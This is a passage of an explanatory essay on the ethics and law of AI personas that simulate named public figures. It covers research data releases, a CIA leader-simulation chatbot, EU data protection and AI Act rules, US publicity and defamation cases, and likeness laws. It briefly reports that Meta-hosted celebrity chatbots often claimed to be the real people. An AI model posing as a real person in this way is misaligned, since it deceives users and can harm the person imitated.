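Politicians ask voters for power, and the public needs to know what they will do with it. Actors and athletes seek an audience rather than political power, so the argument from accountability gives researchers much less reason to simulate a film star's views on abortion than a senator's.

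Celebrities are also more likely to have kept their political views to themselves. For years Taylor Swift stayed out of party politics, and some people on the far right claimed her as one of their own. In October 2018 she endorsed two Democrats in Tennessee. A persona of Swift from before then could only have guessed at her politics, perhaps from her being a country singer from a conservative state.

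False attributions can also force people to disclose what they would rather keep private. In August 2024 Donald Trump shared AI-generated images suggesting that Swift supported him. When she endorsed Kamala Harris the next month, she said the images had convinced her she needed to be transparent about how she planned to vote.

The public record does not reveal Serena Williams's political affiliation, so Tang and colleagues wanted to avoid labels that depended on it. Its absence from the record is also a good reason not to probe her politics.

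Commercial use gives celebrities another reason to object. Actors earn a living partly through their voice and manner, so an unauthorised chatbot of an actor may compete with the real person. This objection doesn't apply to a senator's voting record, because senators can't charge for access to it.

Some celebrities campaign, donate and endorse, and researchers can study what they say publicly about politics as they would anyone else's public advocacy. The subject of a question is therefore a better guide to whether consent is needed than the person's job. Researchers need no permission to study Arnold Schwarzenegger's vetoes as governor of California. They have far less reason to simulate his views on marriage, or those of a senator who has never been an actor.

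Politicians may have a stronger claim against impersonation than film stars do. In 2025 somebody used AI to imitate the voice and writing of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, in messages to three foreign ministers and other officials. Fake messages from a secretary of state could affect relations between countries, whereas one from a film star can cheat a fan.

### What researchers have released

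The studies in this field have adopted very different policies.

| Study | Names its subjects? | What the researchers released |
|---|---|---|
| InterviewSim | No | The method of collecting and scoring interviews, and a synthetic sample |
| European Parliament | Yes | Personas and code |
| Federal Reserve | Yes | Statements, code and a live index |
| WikiPersonas | Yes | Questions, answers and preference labels |
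| Dennett model | Yes | Dennett's answers and the model's |

InterviewSim does the most to protect the people it studies. An institutional ethics review covered the study. Li and colleagues replaced names with codes and withheld the transcripts, the list of people, the links to the interviews and the trained models. They also did not name the platforms that hosted the interviews, because that could help someone identify the interviewees.

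The drawback is that outsiders cannot check the result. Li and colleagues report, for instance, that 10 of 300 sampled statements in their fact summaries contradicted the interviews, and that a researcher agreed with the marked answer on 294 of 300 quiz questions. These figures are reassuring, but readers cannot verify them. Another team could apply the method to other people, but if it got a different result, nobody could tell whether the difference came from the people or from a mistake in the original data.

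Withholding the names also prevents the people it protects from finding out that they are in the dataset, so they cannot correct a wrongly attributed interview or ask Li and colleagues to remove them.

In Helm and Dassori's Federal Reserve data, each extracted statement comes with the official's exact words and a link to the source, so the official or anyone else can show when a statement is wrong. This openness suits speeches that officials gave as part of their jobs, but it would be harder to defend for 11 hours of a musician's reminiscences.

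Withholding a study's personas or models does not always protect anyone, either. A stranger could type out one of the short European Parliament personas in a minute, so keeping them secret would have done little to prevent impersonation, and it would have made the study harder to check. Withholding the models that Li and colleagues trained on individual people's interviews offers more protection, because those would take far more work to recreate.

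Tang and colleagues released their data with a warning against using models trained on it to imitate famous people's opinions, except for research. They have no way to enforce this because anyone can download the data.

Protecting the person a model represents can also affect the test. *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, which tested a model of Dennett, left out one of the model's answers because it was potentially offensive. That was considerate towards Dennett, but removing bad answers can make a model look more convincing than it is. The paper dropped only one answer and reported doing so, which is a reasonable compromise.

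Controlled access is another option. When Park and colleagues first published their study of 1,052 Americans, they proposed giving everyone access to the combined results and reviewing researchers' requests to query individual personas. A similar system for InterviewSim would let a few outsiders check the transcripts without making them public.

### Spies and companies

Outside research, people who build personas may have no interest in asking for consent. The CIA spent two years developing a tool that lets analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers, according to The Star's *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report from that January. The tool helps analysts combine spies' reports with public information, as they already did, to predict how a leader will behave.

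The CIA was profiling leaders long before it had chatbots. CSIS's *Intelligence Advantage* quotes the agency's 1978 assessment of Léopold Senghor, the president of Senegal, which described him as having "an impressive blend of intellectual and political skills". A chatbot's first-person answer can look more like evidence of what the leader thinks than that profile, which was an analyst's opinion written in the third person.

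Nobody expects an intelligence agency to ask a foreign president for consent. Accuracy is the more serious worry, because a persona that wrongly suggests a leader will back down in a crisis could endanger many people besides the leader. The *Question Time* experiment showed that people can find an imitation more authentic than the real speaker even when its content differs. The CIA can compare its chatbots' predictions with what leaders later did, but outsiders cannot see the results. GZERO Media's *Can the CIA’s AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders* reports that the agency's technology chief praised how quickly and cheaply it had built the tool, but that the agency gave no further details, including about the technology behind it.

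Companies have made unauthorised personas available to the public. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's platforms had hosted flirtatious chatbots of Taylor Swift, Scarlett Johansson, Anne Hathaway and Selena Gomez without their permission. Users had made many of them with Meta's tools, but a Meta employee had made at least three, including two of Swift. The chatbots often insisted they were the real people. Meta removed about a dozen of them shortly before the report.

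A less obvious case is Grammarly, a writing assistant that offered users feedback presented as inspired by named writers and scholars, some of them dead. After people who had never agreed to this complained, the company first invited them to opt out and then, in March 2026, withdrew the feature. Grammarly didn't claim that the suggestions came from the writers, but it used their reputations to sell advice they had not given.

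Commercial use need not involve impersonation. Helm and Dassori both work for private firms, but their index gives investors a number rather than a statement in an official's voice. Central bankers have long attracted that kind of analysis.

### Which safeguards answer which objections?

A ban on first-person output addresses most of the risk of impersonation. "The record suggests that the senator would oppose this" makes it clear who is speaking, and a link to the evidence lets the reader check it. The ban would barely limit tests of votes or multiple-choice answers, but it would rule out tests of how someone speaks or reasons, unless researchers kept the output private or had permission, as with Dennett. It also doesn't limit what researchers gather about a person. "The record suggests that the musician is no longer religious" is just as intrusive as the same claim in the first person.

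That objection calls for a different rule, against inferring views that the person has never stated. Most of the tests on public figures could continue under it, because when researchers hold out an interview answer for the model to infer, the person has already made that view public. The rule would stop researchers from asking a celebrity's persona about abortion and publishing the result if the celebrity has never stated a view on it. It would also stop an AI delegate from inferring what someone would think about a new question, which is what a delegate most needs to do. A delegate's user can consent to that, but a stranger in a dataset has not. Forecasts of officials' votes need an exception, because a legislator's next vote is public business even before the legislator announces it.

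Neither rule gives people any control over whether they are simulated. A right to object does, without requiring researchers to get 1,000 signatures first. That right should be stronger for an actor's interviews than for a senator's votes, since a senator who could veto unflattering forecasts could escape scrutiny. Researchers should also report how many people objected, because the people who object may be the hardest to simulate.

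The right to opt out does little for people who don't know they are in the test, as Grammarly's offer of an opt-out showed. Publishing the list of names would tell them, but it would also expose them to the risks that Li and colleagues wanted to avoid. Researchers could instead write privately to each person or their agent before releasing anything, while removal is still possible.

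## What the law says about simulating a named person

Suppose a university team in Denmark builds a test set of 100 legislators and 100 celebrities, half of them European and half American. It collects their recorded views, has a model generate new answers in their names, and wants to publish everything, including the trained personas. The team's legal position differs for each thing it publishes.

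### Political opinions in EU data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable living person, including information already public. A roll-call vote is therefore personal data. Because the university is in the EU, the regulation protects the American subjects as well as the European ones. Member states decide whether to protect data about the dead, and Denmark does so for ten years after death.

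Every use of personal data needs a legal basis, and universities can usually rely on their public task of doing research. Article 9 also bans anyone from processing data about political opinions, religion, health or sexual orientation, among other protected categories, unless an exception applies. One exception is explicit consent. Without it, the team has two main options.

The first is the exception for data that the person has "manifestly made public", which the EU's Court of Justice reads narrowly. In a 2023 case about Meta, it held that people who visit a website or click a "like" button do not make the information public unless they have clearly chosen to show it to an unlimited number of people. A speech in parliament or an endorsement on a public Instagram account easily meets that standard. A roll-call vote probably does too, since members know that parliament will publish it. Hillary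 Clinton's leaked speeches would not meet it, because somebody else made them public.

The exception also covers only what the person disclosed. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. In 2024 the court held that this did not allow Meta to use other data about his orientation, gathered elsewhere, to choose advertisements for him. By the same reasoning, if a singer criticises one abortion law in an interview, the exception covers that criticism but not her other political views.

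The other option is the exception for scientific research, which requires a basis in EU or national law and safeguards for the people concerned. Denmark allows researchers to use sensitive data for studies of significant importance to society. They may not reuse the data for other purposes, and they need the data protection authority's permission before publishing it in a scientific journal. So this exception helps the team much more with running its test than with publishing everything.

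The GDPR also requires researchers to replace names with codes wherever the research can still achieve its purpose. The team could do this, as the InterviewSim researchers did. The team must also normally tell people that it holds their data. There is an exception if this would take disproportionate effort, but that would be hard to argue for 200 people who nearly all have a press office or an agent.

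Freedom of expression limits all these rules. The Danish government's *Act amending the Copyright Act* (2025), a draft bill with a long commentary on existing law, notes that data protection rules do not apply where they would conflict with freedom of expression and information. This exception should protect an article that discusses a senator's views, but it is less clear whether it protects a downloadable file of 200 people's political views.

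### When the opinion is only a guess

An inferred opinion about a named person is personal data. In 2017 the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's exam paper were the candidate's personal data, because the term covers opinions and assessments about someone as well as facts. In the 2023 Meta case, it added that the ban on processing sensitive data applies whether or not the information is correct.

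In an Austrian case, the postal service did something close to what a persona does. It used an algorithm to estimate people's political leanings from social and demographic data, without asking them. One man sued after learning that it had assigned him a strong affinity with a party he found offensive. The Austrian courts treated the estimate as data about his political opinions. The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that he had to show actual damage to get compensation, but it did not have to be serious.

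This makes the generated answers harder to publish than the recorded views. If the singer has never discussed gun control, she cannot have made her view of it public, so the team cannot use that exception for a persona's answer on the subject and would need her explicit consent or the research exception. The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate. The team can reasonably defend a wrong answer that is labeled as a model's prediction, with a date and a score, but not one presented as the singer's opinion.

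Releasing a trained persona raises the same problem. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, issued an opinion on when an AI model itself contains personal data. One of its examples is a generative model trained on recordings of one person's voice to mimic it. A model trained on one person's interviews to reproduce their views seems very similar.

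### Labels under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's transparency rules, in Article 50, protect the people who read or hear AI output rather than the people it imitates. According to Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026), most of them have applied since 2 August 2026. Companies whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output, so that duty now applies to them as well. Three duties concern text:

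- Anyone who provides a chatbot must tell users that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.
- Anyone who provides a system that generates text must mark the output in a form that software can detect.
- Anyone who uses AI to write text that informs the public on matters of public interest must say so, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

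A separate duty to label deepfakes does not cover text, because the Act defines a deepfake as image, audio or video content. Fines for breaking the rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency*. Text generated before 2 August needs no label, according to The Nation Thailand's *EU to enforce AI content labelling rules from August 2*.

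If the Danish team used a commercial model, the company behind the model has to mark the output. The team's generated answers probably do not count as text informing the public about taxes or abortion, because the team is publishing them to document a test. The Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. The team would probably lose that exemption if it put its personas online for anyone to talk to, and would then have to tell visitors that they were talking to an AI.

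Article 50 requires only a label. A chatbot simulating a senator could comply even if it got every one of the senator's views wrong and the senator had not consented to it.

### Using someone's name in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, so the American subjects would have to rely on narrower rights. The right of publicity, which comes from state law, lets people control the commercial use of their identity. California's statute covers a person's name, voice, signature, photograph and likeness when somebody uses them on products or in advertising.

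Courts have sometimes protected more than a person's name and face. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed Vanna White, a game show presenter, to pursue a claim against Samsung over an advertisement showing a robot in a wig and gown beside a game board. The advertisement used neither her name nor her face, but the robot was easy to recognize as her. She would have an easier case against a company that sold a text persona called "Ask Vanna", because it would also use her name.

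The First Amendment's guarantee of free speech gives research and commentary much more protection. In 2018 a California appeals court threw out Olivia de Havilland's claims over a television drama in which an actress played her and spoke invented lines. The court said that a person portrayed in such a work "does not own history" and has no veto over the portrayal. Academic work on politicians has at least as strong a claim to protection. The team's paper and a free dataset are therefore unlikely to violate anyone's right of publicity, and they are much less risky than Grammarly's use of writers' names to sell a product.

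### Defamation and the first chatbot rulings

Defamation law protects reputation. The claimant must generally show that someone communicated a false and damaging statement of fact about them to another person, and was at fault in doing so. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public officials have also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Supreme Court later extended this rule to other public figures, so it would apply to nearly everyone in the team's test set.

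Most of a persona's mistakes would not be defamatory. Saying that a senator supports a nature law she voted against does little harm to her reputation. An invented confession to taking a bribe does more, especially if it is written in the first person. In *Masson v. New Yorker* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a made-up quotation can be defamatory if it materially changes the meaning of what the person said. The Court reasoned that readers usually take words in quotation marks to be the speaker's own, but accepted that they will not when a work is plainly hypothetical or fictional.

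Scoring the generated answers against the record gives the team a list of answers it knows are wrong. If it published a damaging answer from that list without a warning, the list would be good evidence of actual malice. Printing the score beside each answer avoids this problem.

Courts have only begun to decide what happens when a chatbot makes a false statement about someone. In 2023 ChatGPT falsely told a journalist, Fred Riehl, that the radio host Mark Walters faced a lawsuit for embezzlement. Riehl found the mistake within an hour and a half, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025). A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on three separate grounds. It found that no reasonable reader in Riehl's position, who had seen warnings about errors, would have taken the output as fact, that Walters had shown neither negligence nor actual malice, and that he could not recover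 damages.

In July 2026 a Delaware court let a similar case go ahead. The activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's AI falsely accused him of sexual assault and invented a criminal record for him. Google does not contend that the statements are true, but it argued that its warnings meant nobody could reasonably rely on the output. The judge declined to decide that question without evidence of which warnings users had seen. Starbuck has not won, because Delaware requires only that a claim be conceivable at this stage. The ruling does mean that a disclaimer does not automatically end a case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026) reproduces much of the decision.

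A court in Munich has been stricter, treating Google's AI summaries as Google's own statements. It issued a temporary injunction after the summaries wrongly linked two publishers to scams, and rejected the argument that users could check the linked sources. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026) argues that Google could be liable in the United States too, because the law that shields websites from liability for other people's posts does not cover text a company's own system creates.

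These cases concern companies whose systems answered users automatically. A research team that reads, selects and publishes generated answers looks more like an ordinary publisher, and would find it harder to claim that it did not know what the model had written. But the team has the advantage of presenting the answers in context. If a table is headed "model predictions" and shows the real answer in the next column, almost nobody would mistake a generated answer for a quotation. If someone copied the answer elsewhere without that context, that person might be at fault instead of the team.

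### New laws on voice and likeness

Legislators have responded to deepfakes with laws on "digital replicas", meaning realistic computer-generated imitations of a person. The table shows some state laws and two prominent bills as of early December 2026.

| Law or bill | Status | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | In force since July 2024 | Name, photograph, voice and likeness |
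| Illinois's digital replica law | In force since January 2025 | People imitated in sound recordings and audiovisual works |
| California's law on dead celebrities | In force since January 2025 | Voice and likeness in sound recordings and audiovisual works |
| NO FAKES Act (US Congress) | Not yet law | Voice and visual likeness |
| Bill L 49 (Denmark) | Not yet law | Appearance, voice and movements |

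The NO FAKES Act would create the first federal right of this kind. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by a unanimous voice vote on 18 June 2026, although three Republican senators raised First Amendment concerns (Radio Ink, *Senate Panel Advances NO FAKES Act to Protect On-Air Voices*, 2026). It was still awaiting a full Senate vote in mid-July (Siler, *Senate Judiciary Committee Unanimously Advances NO FAKES Act*, 2026), and there is no sign that either chamber has passed it since. The right would last for up to 70 years after death. Mondaq's *Senate Committee Advances Bill To Protect Name, Image, Likeness And Voice* lists exclusions for news reporting, parody and criticism, and an exemption for non-commercial research at accredited nonprofit educational institutions.

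Denmark's proposal has moved more slowly than early coverage suggested. The government first planned for it to take effect in March 2026, but had not introduced a bill by that year's general election. IBTimes UK's *Why Does Owning Your Own Face Need a Law?* reports that the culture minister introduced L 49 on 8 October and that parliament held its first reading on 22 October. According to RTV Slon's *Danska želi zabraniti AI lažne snimke građana*, the bill then went to committee with a proposed start date of 1 January 2027.

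L 49 would bar people from publishing realistic digital imitations of anyone's physical characteristics without consent, during that person's life and for 50 years afterwards. It would exempt satire and political criticism unless they amount to seriously dangerous misinformation. Victims could sue, but violating the new personal right would carry no criminal penalty. The government also wants to give victims a clear legal ground for demanding that online platforms remove an imitation.

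### Do likeness laws reach a text-only persona?

These laws mostly do not cover a persona that only writes. L 49 and the NO FAKES Act protect how a person looks and sounds, and written text imitates neither. The Danish government's 2025 commentary defines physical characteristics as appearance, voice, movements and similar features that make someone recognisable. A typed paragraph opposing a wealth tax has none of these, even if it captures the person's reasoning perfectly. Tennessee's law also protects names, but a name only identifies the persona, and the law gives nobody a right in their opinions. Copyright protects the particular words someone wrote, but not the views those words express.

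So these laws could apply to the team only if it gave its personas cloned voices or faces. Even then, it might not break them. According to the 2025 Danish commentary, an imitation explicitly labeled as digitally generated falls outside the protection because nobody is likely to confuse it with the real person. In the United States, the research exemption in the NO FAKES Act might cover the team, but probably not a company that used the team's dataset to sell talking versions of the celebrities.

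Existing Danish criminal law could apply to text that L 49 would not cover. Anyone who uses information about another person, including their name, to improperly impersonate them can face a fine or up to six months in prison. A clearly labelled research persona should not violate this law, but a stranger who downloaded it and used it to write to voters as the legislator might.

European law may eventually protect more than a person's voice and image. On 12 November 2026 the European Parliament adopted a resolution asking the EU to consider adding protection for personal identity and likeness to its Charter of Fundamental Rights, according to Biometric Update's *Deepfake era puts likeness in legal spotlight*. "Identity" could include the opinions that a machine attributes to someone. But the resolution is not binding, and every member state would have to agree to change the charter.
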